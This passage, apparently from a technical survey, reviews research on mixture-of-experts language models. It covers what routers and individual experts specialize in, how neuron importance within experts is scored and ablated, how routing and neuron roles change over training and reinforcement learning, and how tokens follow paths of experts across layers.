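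Routing also reflects things other than word sense. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, examined which experts gpt-oss uses when it produces the marker that opens its final answer. The experts in use showed whether the model was set to low, medium or high reasoning effort, with less than 1% confusion between neighbouring levels. At the token that ends a Qwen model's reply, they showed which of ten problems the model had been solving. However, the router's input at that point is the hidden state of the preceding token, and that token can vary, so this second result may partly reflect token identity. Expert selections certainly carry a lot of information about token identity. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from the expert selections alone.

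### Patterns that are hard to interpret

Routing can depend on context without following any division a person would recognize. Wang and colleagues collected solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 competition mathematics questions, and compared the experts that three MoE models used to process them. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. The sets for different reasoning models' solutions to the same question overlapped by only about 60%. This was no more than the overlap between one reasoning model's solutions to different questions, and far less than the overlap between one reasoning model's repeated solutions to the same question.

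Which model wrote a solution therefore affected the routing about as much as what the solution was about. This may be because models differ in phrasing, layout and habits of reasoning, all of which hidden states reflect. The experiment did not compare different models answering different questions, a comparison that would show how much a shared question contributes to the overlap. The 60% overlap is also hard to judge without knowing how large the sets are. If each contained three-quarters of the experts, random sets would overlap by 60% too.

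In another test, the model Ling-mini was given pairs of related prompts. Some pairs asked about different concepts in the same style, and others asked it to solve the same mathematics problem in different languages. While reading the prompts, the model used nearly identical experts for both members of a pair. Once it began to answer, its routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing during reading did not indicate which pairs would diverge. Recording routing only while a model reads its prompt could therefore miss most of the variation.

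In the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts. Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on one handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics. But it rose substantially on texts that included the model's answers, so the experts that had seemed dispensable were necessary.

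Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was preparing its first words, which are much the same for every prompt ("We need to ..."). As evidence, they report that the effect shrank when they removed the chat-message formatting, and that they found no comparable collapse in an ERNIE model not trained for reasoning. If they are right, the deep layers treated the two texts alike because the next step was the same for both. This would still be a sensible division of labour, but based on upcoming output rather than subject.

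### Geometry and function

The word "myth" in the paper's title overstates its argument. Routing follows the geometry of hidden states, which often doesn't match human categories. But training also shapes that geometry. If two kinds of token need the same processing, training can place them close together in the directions that the router uses, so that routing by geometry is also routing by function. The paper concludes that specialization is crucial to how well these models work, but it undermines the assumption that an expert will specialize in a subject such as medicine or law.

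Ahrac and colleagues found evidence that experts in OLMoE depend on the same information the router uses to choose them. They left the selection and weighting of experts unchanged, but removed the part of each selected expert's input that lies along its router row. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing other directions taken from the same expert's weights. Some of this gap may arise because the router selects an expert when the input points along that expert's row, so the removed part tends to be large.

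Ternovtsii and Bilak's small model explicitly routes by geometry, and some of its experts have measurable individual effects. Pushing the routing toward an expert associated with words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of time-related words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of time-related words by 34%, and blocking another lowered that of place names and similar words by 23%. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because experts chosen at random from 1,024 would rarely be active. For two other categories, blocking the expected expert had almost no effect because the router seldom selected it for the test prompts.

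Experts can evidently make different contributions even when they receive similar inputs. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found that the inputs of different experts occupied heavily overlapping sets of directions in six models. When they introduced the selected experts one at a time in three of these models, adding a later expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

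Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens that resemble each other or tokens that require the same operation. Similar tokens usually require the same operation, so observing how routers handle ordinary text will not distinguish these possibilities. A decisive test would need tokens that have dissimilar hidden states but require the same operation, and would check both which experts the router chooses and what those experts do.

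## What a single expert specializes in

Researchers disagree about what an individual expert does. Some report that experts tend to specialize in broad subjects such as code or biology, and others that they respond mainly to particular tokens. Herbst and colleagues reject both views and conclude that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues conclude that a typical expert handles several unrelated things. Researchers disagree partly because they used different measurements.

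### Counting where each subject's tokens go

The evidence on subjects comes mostly from routing shares. Researchers run texts from several sources through a model and calculate, for each expert and each source,

routing share = tokens from the source that the router sends to the expert / all tokens from the source

The results form a table with a row for each expert and a column for each source. If the router used all experts equally and ignored the source, every entry would be the number of active experts divided by the total, which is 2/8 = 25% for Mixtral and 8/64 = 12.5% for OLMoE.

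In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) measured how often each expert was chosen for different kinds of text from the Pile, a public text collection, in the first, 16th and last layers of their model. They were surprised to find that physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the experts in very similar proportions. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics questions differed slightly. The routing was not random, though. In the 16th layer, 24% to 28% of tokens had the same first-choice expert as the token before, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

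*OLMoE* reported that experts in its own model clearly specialized by subject. One expert in the first layer received nearly all arXiv tokens, and many others received far more or far less than the even share of 12.5% of tokens from a specialized source. General web text was spread more evenly across experts. Herbst and colleagues also cite work from DeepSeek as evidence for specialization by subject. The OLMoE developers repeated the count on Mixtral and found the same flat pattern that Mixtral's developers had reported. They suspected this was because Mixtral began as a dense model, but its small number of large experts could also explain it.

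An expert can have a high routing share for a source and still process mostly tokens from other sources. Suppose arXiv papers make up 2% of the tokens, and an expert receives half of the arXiv tokens and a tenth of all others. Its routing share for arXiv is 50%, but arXiv supplies about 9% of the tokens it processes (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 of all tokens come to it from arXiv and 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 from other sources, and 0.010 / 0.108 ≈ 9%).

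An expert can also appear to prefer a subject only because of the tokens it receives. One expert in *OpenMoE* seemed to specialize in mathematics and code because it received symbols common in both. Conversely, an expert that completes word endings might be used equally across all subjects and look unspecialized.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise further objections in *SAE Interprets MoE*. Researchers choose the categories in advance and usually pick a few broad ones. Each label applies to a whole text, but the router decides token by token, so the story in a mathematics word problem counts as mathematics. The count also records only that the router selected an expert, not how much the expert contributed.

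Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of the whole text, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. A few experts strongly preferred code or arXiv papers, but most ratios were close to or below 1. These findings conflict less with those of *OLMoE* than the two papers' conclusions do, because *OLMoE* emphasizes the exceptional experts and Lasy and colleagues emphasize the typical ones.

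Which tokens researchers count also matters. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMoE and two other models on exam questions from nine subject areas, and found the experts with the highest average router weights in each area. In OLMoE, the sets of eight experts for different areas had an average overlap score of 0.87, where seven shared experts would give 0.78 and eight would give 1. The researchers call the shared experts a "standing committee" that serves all subjects. By default, however, they recorded the router's output only at the last token of each question. Exam questions in a fixed format often end the same way, so the overlap may reflect the format.

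What an expert specializes in may also differ between models. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

### Whether experts have cleaner neurons

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside each expert. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones using k-sparse probing. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a concept from a network's internal values, and a k-sparse probe uses only k neurons. To choose them, Herbst and colleagues calculated for each neuron j

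aⱼ = |average activity when the concept is present − average activity when it is absent|

and kept the k neurons with the highest values, for k from 1 to 64. If one neuron detects a concept about as well as 64 do, it may be dedicated to that concept. If detection takes many neurons, the network has spread the concept across them, as superposition would lead one to expect.

The 58 concepts included parts of speech, LaTeX elements such as superscripts, code elements such as function definitions, and surface properties such as capital letters. Probes on MoE models often came close to their best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) with a single neuron. Probes on dense models did much worse with one neuron and caught up somewhat with more. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Among the MoE models, those that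 run a smaller fraction of their experts scored higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts, did better than Mixtral.

However, the method gives MoE models some advantages. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues sampled 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They tested a dense sublayer on all the tokens but an expert only on those its router had sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. If 90% of the tokens an expert received were examples of the concept, a probe that always predicted the concept would score 0.95 without using any neuron. The filtering could also make the task harder by leaving only negative examples that resemble the positive ones.

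They then reported the best layer for each concept and, in MoE models, the best expert. They were choosing from 32 sublayers in OLMo-7B, but from 1,024 experts in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An average expert in the Qwen model would receive only about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, with 78 of those in its test set. With so many experts and such small samples, some experts are likely to score well by luck. Luck would help Mixtral less, because it has 256 experts and each would receive about 1,250 tokens. The apparent benefit of sparser routing could therefore be partly due to luck.

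A fairer test would evaluate every expert's neurons on all 5,000 tokens, counting them as inactive on tokens the router did not send to that expert. Even then, a neuron that detects superscripts well might also respond to something the sample did not contain.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the underlying idea in networks small enough to measure superposition directly. Each network had to compress and then rebuild a list of 100 numbers, each representing one feature and often zero. A dense network compressed the list into 20 numbers, while the MoE networks divided the same capacity among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. As the number of experts rose, this figure fell towards 1, the point at which features no longer need to share dimensions. But the dense network rebuilt its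 input more accurately than any MoE network, although the gap shrank with more experts.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the cleaner storage to sparser routing. But the fraction of active experts stayed between 20% and 25% in this comparison, so the number of experts is more likely the cause. Other tests, with one active expert out of one, two or three, support their view. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition. A network can meet that definition by keeping its features at right angles to one another, without giving any of them its own neuron, so the toy results do not directly confirm the probing results.

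One study defines an expert as specialized in a feature if the expert stores that feature fairly cleanly and the router sends it inputs in which only that feature is active. In 100 networks with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 46% of experts stored no feature cleanly. An expert that cleanly stored exactly one feature handled about 10% of all inputs, but 67% of those in which only that feature was active. The features in these networks are independent of one another, so the experiment cannot show whether experts group related features or unrelated ones.

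### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe entire experts in words. An expert that the router selects may still add almost nothing, so they measured its activity on a token x by the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state, wᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. They cut 2 million tokens of text into 32-token passages and, for each expert, kept the 40 passages with the highest peak activity. A language model read 20 of these, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely at each peak, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to distinguish ten more of the expert's top passages from ten in which other experts were active.

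Herbst and colleagues labeled every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. In OLMoE, one expert in an early layer helps complete chemical names that end in "-amine" or "-ase", one promotes vocabulary from patents and court citations, and one in the last layer supplies closing brackets in LaTeX. An expert in the Qwen model responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Some of these roles are tied to a subject, but Herbst and colleagues argue that a specific operation describes them better.

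To check the labels, they wrote sentences in which an expert, according to its label, should be active on one word and promote another, the target word. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should be active on the second "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each, and calculated how much each expert in the layer contributed directly to the target word's score. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the labelled expert in 80% of cases.

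Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they did not switch any expert off. The top-eight criterion is also weak, because OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the rest contribute zero, so any selected expert with a positive contribution automatically meets it. The test shows that the labels predict routing on new sentences, but only the cases in which the expert ranked first are good evidence that it did the job described.

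They also looked for narrow roles without using labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured how far the tokens each expert promotes depart from its layer's average. In late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But splitting clusters can raise this kind of score and cannot lower it, so finer clusters would tend to score higher whatever the experts did.

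### Experts with several unrelated specialties

Lasy and colleagues observe that text contains many more micro-domains, their term for fine-grained kinds of content, than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under their domain specialization hypothesis, the micro-domains that share an expert are related and together form a subject such as medicine. Under their superposed specialization hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are mostly unrelated.

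One reason to expect unrelated content to share an expert is interference. An expert can store several operations in the same weights if they are rarely needed at the same time, much as a network can store many concepts in few neurons. Text about bruises seldom mentions diodes, so one expert could handle both, while two medical topics would often come up together and interfere. This argument leaves out a possible benefit of grouping related topics, which could reuse some of the same computation.

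The other reason is load balancing. Balancing over only a few texts spreads each subject's tokens across all the experts. Qiu and colleagues found stronger subject preferences when they balanced over more texts, which fits this explanation.

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the hidden states, and found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 of its features would fall in one cluster. Random assignment would spread them over

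50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters

The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, each measured at one deep layer. Both averages are a little over a third of the way from the value for random assignment to the value for a single cluster.

The result rules out experts with one narrow subject, but one cluster is a strict test for a broad subject, since medicine or programming would probably span several of the 50 clusters that cover all kinds of text. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the experts retain some thematic coherence.

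RouterInterp, a method for describing experts, groups example passages by feature. For each of 45 features, a language model receives passages in which the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the router does not select the expert. The model then writes one description that covers all the patterns it finds. For a randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b, the description listed words for injuries ("bruised", "blister"), punctuation in code and legal citations, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

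A second language model then used such descriptions to predict the router's choices in new passages, with these average F1 scores:

| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "selected") | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the expert's strongest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Features of the hidden state (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

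In gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on whole passages without features caught 81% of the positive cases, but only 30% of their positive predictions were right. Descriptions that used features caught 64% of the positive cases, and 47% of their positive predictions were right. RouterInterp's advantage therefore does not come simply from longer, vaguer descriptions that match more passages. In a small check, the scoring model agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

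### What an expert receives and what it contributes

The third row of the table shows the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, who had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. When Lasy and colleagues tested it on OLMoE, which both teams studied, it did worse than a plain list of tokens, and 19% of the labels scored zero. Their test was harder because it used 15 positive passages to 85 negative ones and had stricter rules for a match. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of each, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67.

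The tests also differ in how many of an expert's tokens they cover. An average OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens that Herbst and colleagues processed, but they drew both its label and its test from the 40 passages with its strongest outputs. A high score on that test shows that those outputs have something in common. RouterInterp has to account for every token the router sends to the expert, including those to which the expert adds little. An expert could therefore produce its strongest outputs on one narrow kind of text and still receive a wide variety of tokens.

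The two methods also group things differently. One failed label described an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 passages. The other passages included "An" before "swers", "j" before "ungle", and the first letters of file paths and web addresses. These have no subject in common, so a method that clusters descriptions by meaning might count several specialties. But they could all be cases of one operation, continuing a string from its first characters. A single operation may not account for every bundle. In the gpt-oss expert above, the injury terms and component names include many word fragments, so they might share the task of completing technical terms, but that would not explain the punctuation.

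Zhuo and colleagues measured contributions directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of an expert layer. Because that output is a weighted sum, they could split each feature's activity exactly among the experts:

activity = Σ wᵢ(v · Eᵢ(x)) + constant

where v is the set of weights that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. They applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. In layer 30, the selected expert with the highest router weight had 23% of the total weight on average, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. Selection counts therefore conceal large differences in what the selected experts do.

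An expert counted as a main contributor to a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the feature's activity over a large body of text. In each of the three layers, more than half of the features had exactly one main contributor. For each expert, a language model described up to 2,000 of the features to which that expert was a main contributor, then judged how many belonged to a given theme.

| Expert in layer 30 | Theme | Share of its features | Share of other experts' features |
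|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These experts are more coherent than the ones Lasy and colleagues describe, and their themes are narrower than code or mathematics as a whole. However, the percentages give every feature equal weight, whether it is active on a few dozen tokens or on millions, and an autoencoder with a million features may have thousands for Java alone. The choice of model may also matter. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so less unrelated content has to share an expert.

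Zhuo and colleagues had a language model label all 128 experts in the layer and group the labels. Of these experts, 28 fell under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 fell into groups that are not subjects, such as punctuation and document structure, languages, and names and identifiers, so a table of routing shares by subject would not include these groups.

Expert 72 in this model also combines unrelated themes, contributing to features about algorithms and data structures and to features about exercise and health. If it handles each kind of input in the same way every time, an assessor could treat it as two persistent components that share weights. But ablating the whole expert would remove both components, so it could not separate them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar mixture at the level of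 neurons, in which experts serve several domains but receive more tokens from the domains for which they have the most neurons.

How much experts specialize also changes during training. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses features from sparse autoencoders to measure how much experts specialize by meaning. The score does not rise steadily during training, and it does not keep increasing as the model gets better at predicting text. The paper suggests that there may be an optimal degree of specialization.

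## Neurons inside experts and how their roles change in training

An expert that contributes to features about both algorithms and exercise may use the same neurons for both, or it may contain two sets of neurons that share a router row. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked individual neurons in six MoE models, then followed such rankings through the training of three open model families.

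### Scoring a neuron

On each token, a neuron has an activation a, and it contributes a fixed output vector w multiplied by that activation. The layer then multiplies the expert's whole output by its router weight p. A neuron's importance for a domain is

importance = √(Σ (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

where the sum covers the domain's tokens that the router sends to the expert. Suppose an expert has two neurons, with output vectors of length 2 and 3, and receives three tokens.

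| Token | Router weight | Activation, neuron 1 | Activation, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code token | 0.5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Second code token | 0.4 | 10 | 2 |
| Medical token | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |

For code, neuron 1 scores √(3² + 4²) × 2 = 10 and neuron 2 scores √(0.6² + 0.8²) × 3 = 3. For medicine, they score 1 and 12. The expert handles both domains, but it relies mostly on neuron 1 for code and neuron 2 for medicine. The score also depends on how many tokens the expert receives, so four times as many similar code tokens would double both code scores.

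### Which neurons matter in each domain

Zhou and colleagues used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, while code had only ordinary text. They split each group's 128 documents in half and, for each half, kept the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer, or 6,144 of 98,304 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Two halves of the same group shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, depending on the model, while different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share 6.25%.

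These "domains" partly reflect the format of the text. Ordinary text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared 35% of their top neurons, averaged over four set sizes. That is about twice the average for all pairs of groups, but well below the 61% to 67% shared by two halves of one group. Some of the overlap between halves may reflect the style of the datasets, since both halves come from the same ones.

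Some overlap would also arise by chance, because a domain's top neurons are concentrated in a few experts. The tenth of experts with the most top neurons held 42% to 74% of them. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues calculated a count-preserving baseline, the overlap to expect if each expert supplied its actual number of top neurons but chose them at random:

expected overlap = (1/k) Σ cₑc′ₑ / N

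Here k is the size of each set, N is the number of neurons per expert, and cₑ and c′ₑ are the numbers of neurons from expert e in the two sets. If 300 of an expert's 1,000 neurons were chosen at random for each set, the sets would share 90 of them on average. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expected overlap was 38% and the actual overlap was 66%. Across the six models, the actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected, so the two halves yield similar neurons as well as similar experts.

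That agreement is unlikely to come only from neurons that are strong on every kind of text. If each expert's neurons kept the same order in every domain, different domains would share 29% to 49% of their top neurons. They share only about half as much, so the order within an expert must change with the domain.

Differences in vocabulary explain little of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain neuron overlap. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the 6 to 11 tokens that occur in all the groups, the gap shrank by 9% to 26%. Even a very common token therefore relies on partly different neurons in different domains.

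### How mixed experts can still have preferences

Between 28% and 40% of a domain's top neurons were exclusive, meaning they were in no other domain's top set. Zhou and colleagues called an expert enriched for a domain if the domain's share of exclusive neurons was reliably larger in that expert than in the layer as a whole. If code accounts for 10% of the exclusive neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert, that expert's enrichment for code is 3. The experts enriched for a given domain made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of that domain's exclusive neurons.

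Enrichment also predicted routing on the other half of the documents. The more enriched an expert was for a domain, the more the router tended to favour it for that domain over others. The median rank correlation was 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model. (The paper's introduction gives 0.42 to 0.71, which matches a version of the score without router weights.)

This explains how experts can prefer a domain without being dedicated to it. An expert enriched for code also has neurons for medicine and Chinese, so it receives tokens from those domains too. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a domain received 40% of that domain's expert selections and 14% of those from other domains. In Qwen1.5-MoE the figures were 27% and 23%, so a table of routing shares would look almost flat. Yet in that model, two halves of the same domain shared 58% of their top neurons, while different domains shared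 only 15%. A flat routing table, like the one Jiang and colleagues found for Mixtral, is therefore weak evidence that a model's components don't specialise by subject.

Some of the correlation with routing comes from how the score is computed, because an expert that receives more code tokens accumulates higher code scores. When Zhou and colleagues divided the scores by the number of tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. Same-domain overlap still exceeded cross-domain overlap by 27 to 40 points.

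### Switching the neurons off

The importance score measures the size of a neuron's contribution to the hidden state. Another neuron might cancel that contribution, later layers might not use it, or other neurons might compensate if the neuron were removed. Testing whether the model depends on the neuron therefore requires ablation.

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% of neurons for one domain to zero in every layer. Without the code neurons, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests, where Qwen3.5 had previously scored 98% and 87%. Removing the mathematics neurons lowered scores on GSM8K to 1.1% or less. Removing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points.

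The models clearly depended on these neurons, but Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed. The removed sets include neurons that several domains share, so removing the code neurons may have damaged much more than coding. One comparison suggests some selectivity. In Qwen3.5, removing the neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions cut the score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, from 84% to 37%, while removing the same number of top neurons for ordinary Chinese text cut it only to 77%. In three of the other models, either removal left the score close to chance.

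A pruning experiment gives further evidence that different abilities need different neurons. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those with the highest importance across eleven domains. The pruned model scored 4% on one of the programming tests. It scored 67% when they kept the same number of neurons but based the choice on the five groups of ordinary text. An assessor trying to remove one component of a mixed expert and leave the other intact would still need to test both domains after each ablation.

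### Stable experts with changing contents

To see how this organization develops, Zhou and colleagues computed the same scores at successive checkpoints. They ranked the neurons in each layer by importance, ranked the experts by the sum of their neurons' scores, and correlated the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from general text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

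| Stage | Model | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between pre-training checkpoints | OLMoE | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Between pre-training checkpoints | OpenMoE | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | OLMoE | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instella | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Preference optimization | OLMoE | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Preference optimization | Instella | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Experts look more stable than neurons partly because an expert's total is a sum over a thousand or more neurons. Increases in some neurons can offset decreases in others, so the total can stay the same while the neurons contributing most to it change.

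The small changes accumulate over pre-training. Between the first and last checkpoints, neuron rankings correlated at only 0.337 in OLMoE and 0.450 in OpenMoE, and expert rankings correlated at 0.43 and 0.53, so experts are stable only over short intervals.

OLMoE kept about the same degree of specialization between domains while replacing many of the neurons responsible for it. The gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was 50 points after 20 billion tokens and stayed between 48 and 50 for the rest of pre-training.

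The rankings barely moved after supervised fine-tuning. Part of the reason is probably that the later stages involve much less training than the roughly 150 billion tokens between neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints. OLMoE's rankings also seem to have settled before fine-tuning began, since they correlated at 0.986 across a separate late stage of about 80 billion tokens.

Neurons could change rank because the router sends their expert different tokens. To test this, Zhou and colleagues looked for cases in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron rankings correlated below 0.90. They found 240 such cases in OLMoE, and 209 met both conditions again on new text. In all 240, redistribution within experts was larger than the shifts between experts. The 240 cases are about 4% of the OLMoE comparisons, so they show that neurons can reorganize under a steady load but don't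 establish that they usually do.

A steady load also doesn't guarantee that the same tokens go to the same experts, because two experts could exchange a hundred tokens without any change in either's load. Router saturation, a measure that *OLMoE* introduced, avoids this problem by comparing each token's experts at a checkpoint with its experts at the end of pre-training:

saturation = number of experts in both sets / k, averaged over tokens

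Saturation reached up to about 60% after 1% of pre-training and up to about 80% after 40%, compared with 12.5% for random routing. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was the slowest. At the 1% mark, 60% saturation means that fewer than five of the eight experts were the same, although *OLMoE* describes the model as already using the same eight.

Other models show a similar pattern. In *FLAME-MoE*, most layers passed 70% saturation by the middle of training. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) also found early saturation in two smaller models. Saturation came faster when the router used a sigmoid function to convert each expert's score to a weight separately and then rescaled the weights than when it used softmax.

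Zhou and colleagues' neuron comparison in OLMoE also starts at the 1% mark. By then, up to 60% of the router's choices matched its final ones, but the neuron rankings only weakly resembled the final rankings. The two scales are not directly comparable, but together the results suggest that an expert can keep many of its tokens while the neurons that process them change. A label given to an expert at an early checkpoint may therefore no longer hold later, even if the routing looks the same.

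The label might still be accurate, because two neurons in an expert could exchange roles, which would change the rankings but not the function the expert computes. To test whether the function changed, researchers would have to give the expert's early and late versions the same inputs and compare their output vectors, because the size of the contributions alone is not enough to tell.

### Routing changes in reinforcement learning

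In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. To save time, developers often use one batch of answers for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. Algorithms such as GRPO correct for this by weighting each token by

ratio = token's probability in the updated model / its probability in the model that wrote it

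If an update changes a token's experts, this ratio can jump. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 10% of the experts selected for the same answer changed after each update of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Training with GRPO did not converge properly without routing replay, which records the experts that the old model selected and makes the updated model use them.

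*PR2* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found less change in the same model under different training settings. At the end of a GRPO run without replay, the eight experts for a token in a given layer were the same as before in 76.9% of cases, and one differed in 19.6%. Overall, between 3% and 6% of expert choices had changed.

Some differences in routing involve no learning. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with identical weights in two programs, one for generating answers and one for training. About 10% of the routers selected a different set of experts, and 94% of tokens had a different set in at least one layer. The programs round numbers slightly differently, which can change the last expert selected when two experts' scores are nearly tied.

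Near-ties make it more likely that routing drifts only a little, with a few borderline experts moving in and out of the active set while the others stay. If each update instead changed a random 10% of the routing choices, only about an eighth of the original ones would survive 20 updates.

Ma and colleagues replayed the generating program's routing choices during training. This halved the discrepancy between the output probabilities of the generating and training programs, bringing it close to that of a dense model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek has used the same approach since its V3-0324 model and found it crucial for stable training.

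Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the algorithm that gives Zheng and colleagues' paper its name, avoids the problem in another way. It uses one ratio for the whole answer:

ratio = (answer's probability in the updated model / its probability in the old model)^(1/number of tokens)

A jump at one token then has little effect, and Zheng and colleagues reported that GSPO made replay unnecessary. Dong and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO plus replay on four sets of competition mathematics problems. GSPO's average score was lower with two updates per batch (35.8% against 37.6%), higher with four (36.5% against 33.2%) and slightly lower with eight (33.2% against 33.7%).

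A drawback of replay is that it trains the model with expert choices that its router might no longer make. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the same Qwen team found that replay did not help when each batch was used for only one update. When each batch was used for several updates with a token-by-token ratio, training without replay collapsed early.

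Dong and colleagues address this by predicting which experts the router will prefer after the next few updates and using those experts for both generation and training. The predicted experts matched the updated router's choices in 91% to 92% of cases, compared with 88.8% for ordinary replay. With two updates per batch, the average mathematics score rose from 37.6% to 46.8%. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead has the model try additional experts while generating answers, but still replays the recorded choices during training.

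## Paths of experts across layers

Lasy and colleagues found that one expert in gpt-oss-20b handles words for injuries, punctuation in code and names of electronic components. Knowing that a token went to this expert therefore reveals little about the token. But if the expert chosen in the next layer handled electronic components, French verbs and street names, a token that visited both would probably relate to electronics. Each further layer narrows the possibilities, so an expert path, the sequence of experts that a token visits across layers, could have a single meaning even if every expert on it has several.

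Paths carry information about grammar. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, trained a small classifier to predict a token's part of speech from its path alone. Its accuracy ranged from 72% to 89% across six models, and keeping only the top-scoring expert in each layer lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. Looking up a word's most common part of speech is more accurate, at 91%. The classifier may have partly worked the same way, because the same words appeared in its training and test data and a path carries a good deal of information about which token took it.

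### What the router can and cannot read

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) argues that the path, rather than the expert, is the natural unit for interpreting an MoE model. The argument starts from the observation that a linear router ignores some directions in the hidden state. In the earlier example, every router row multiplied the third number by zero, so the hidden state (2, 1, 5) would split into a part the router can read, (2, 1, 0), and a part it cannot, (0, 0, 5).

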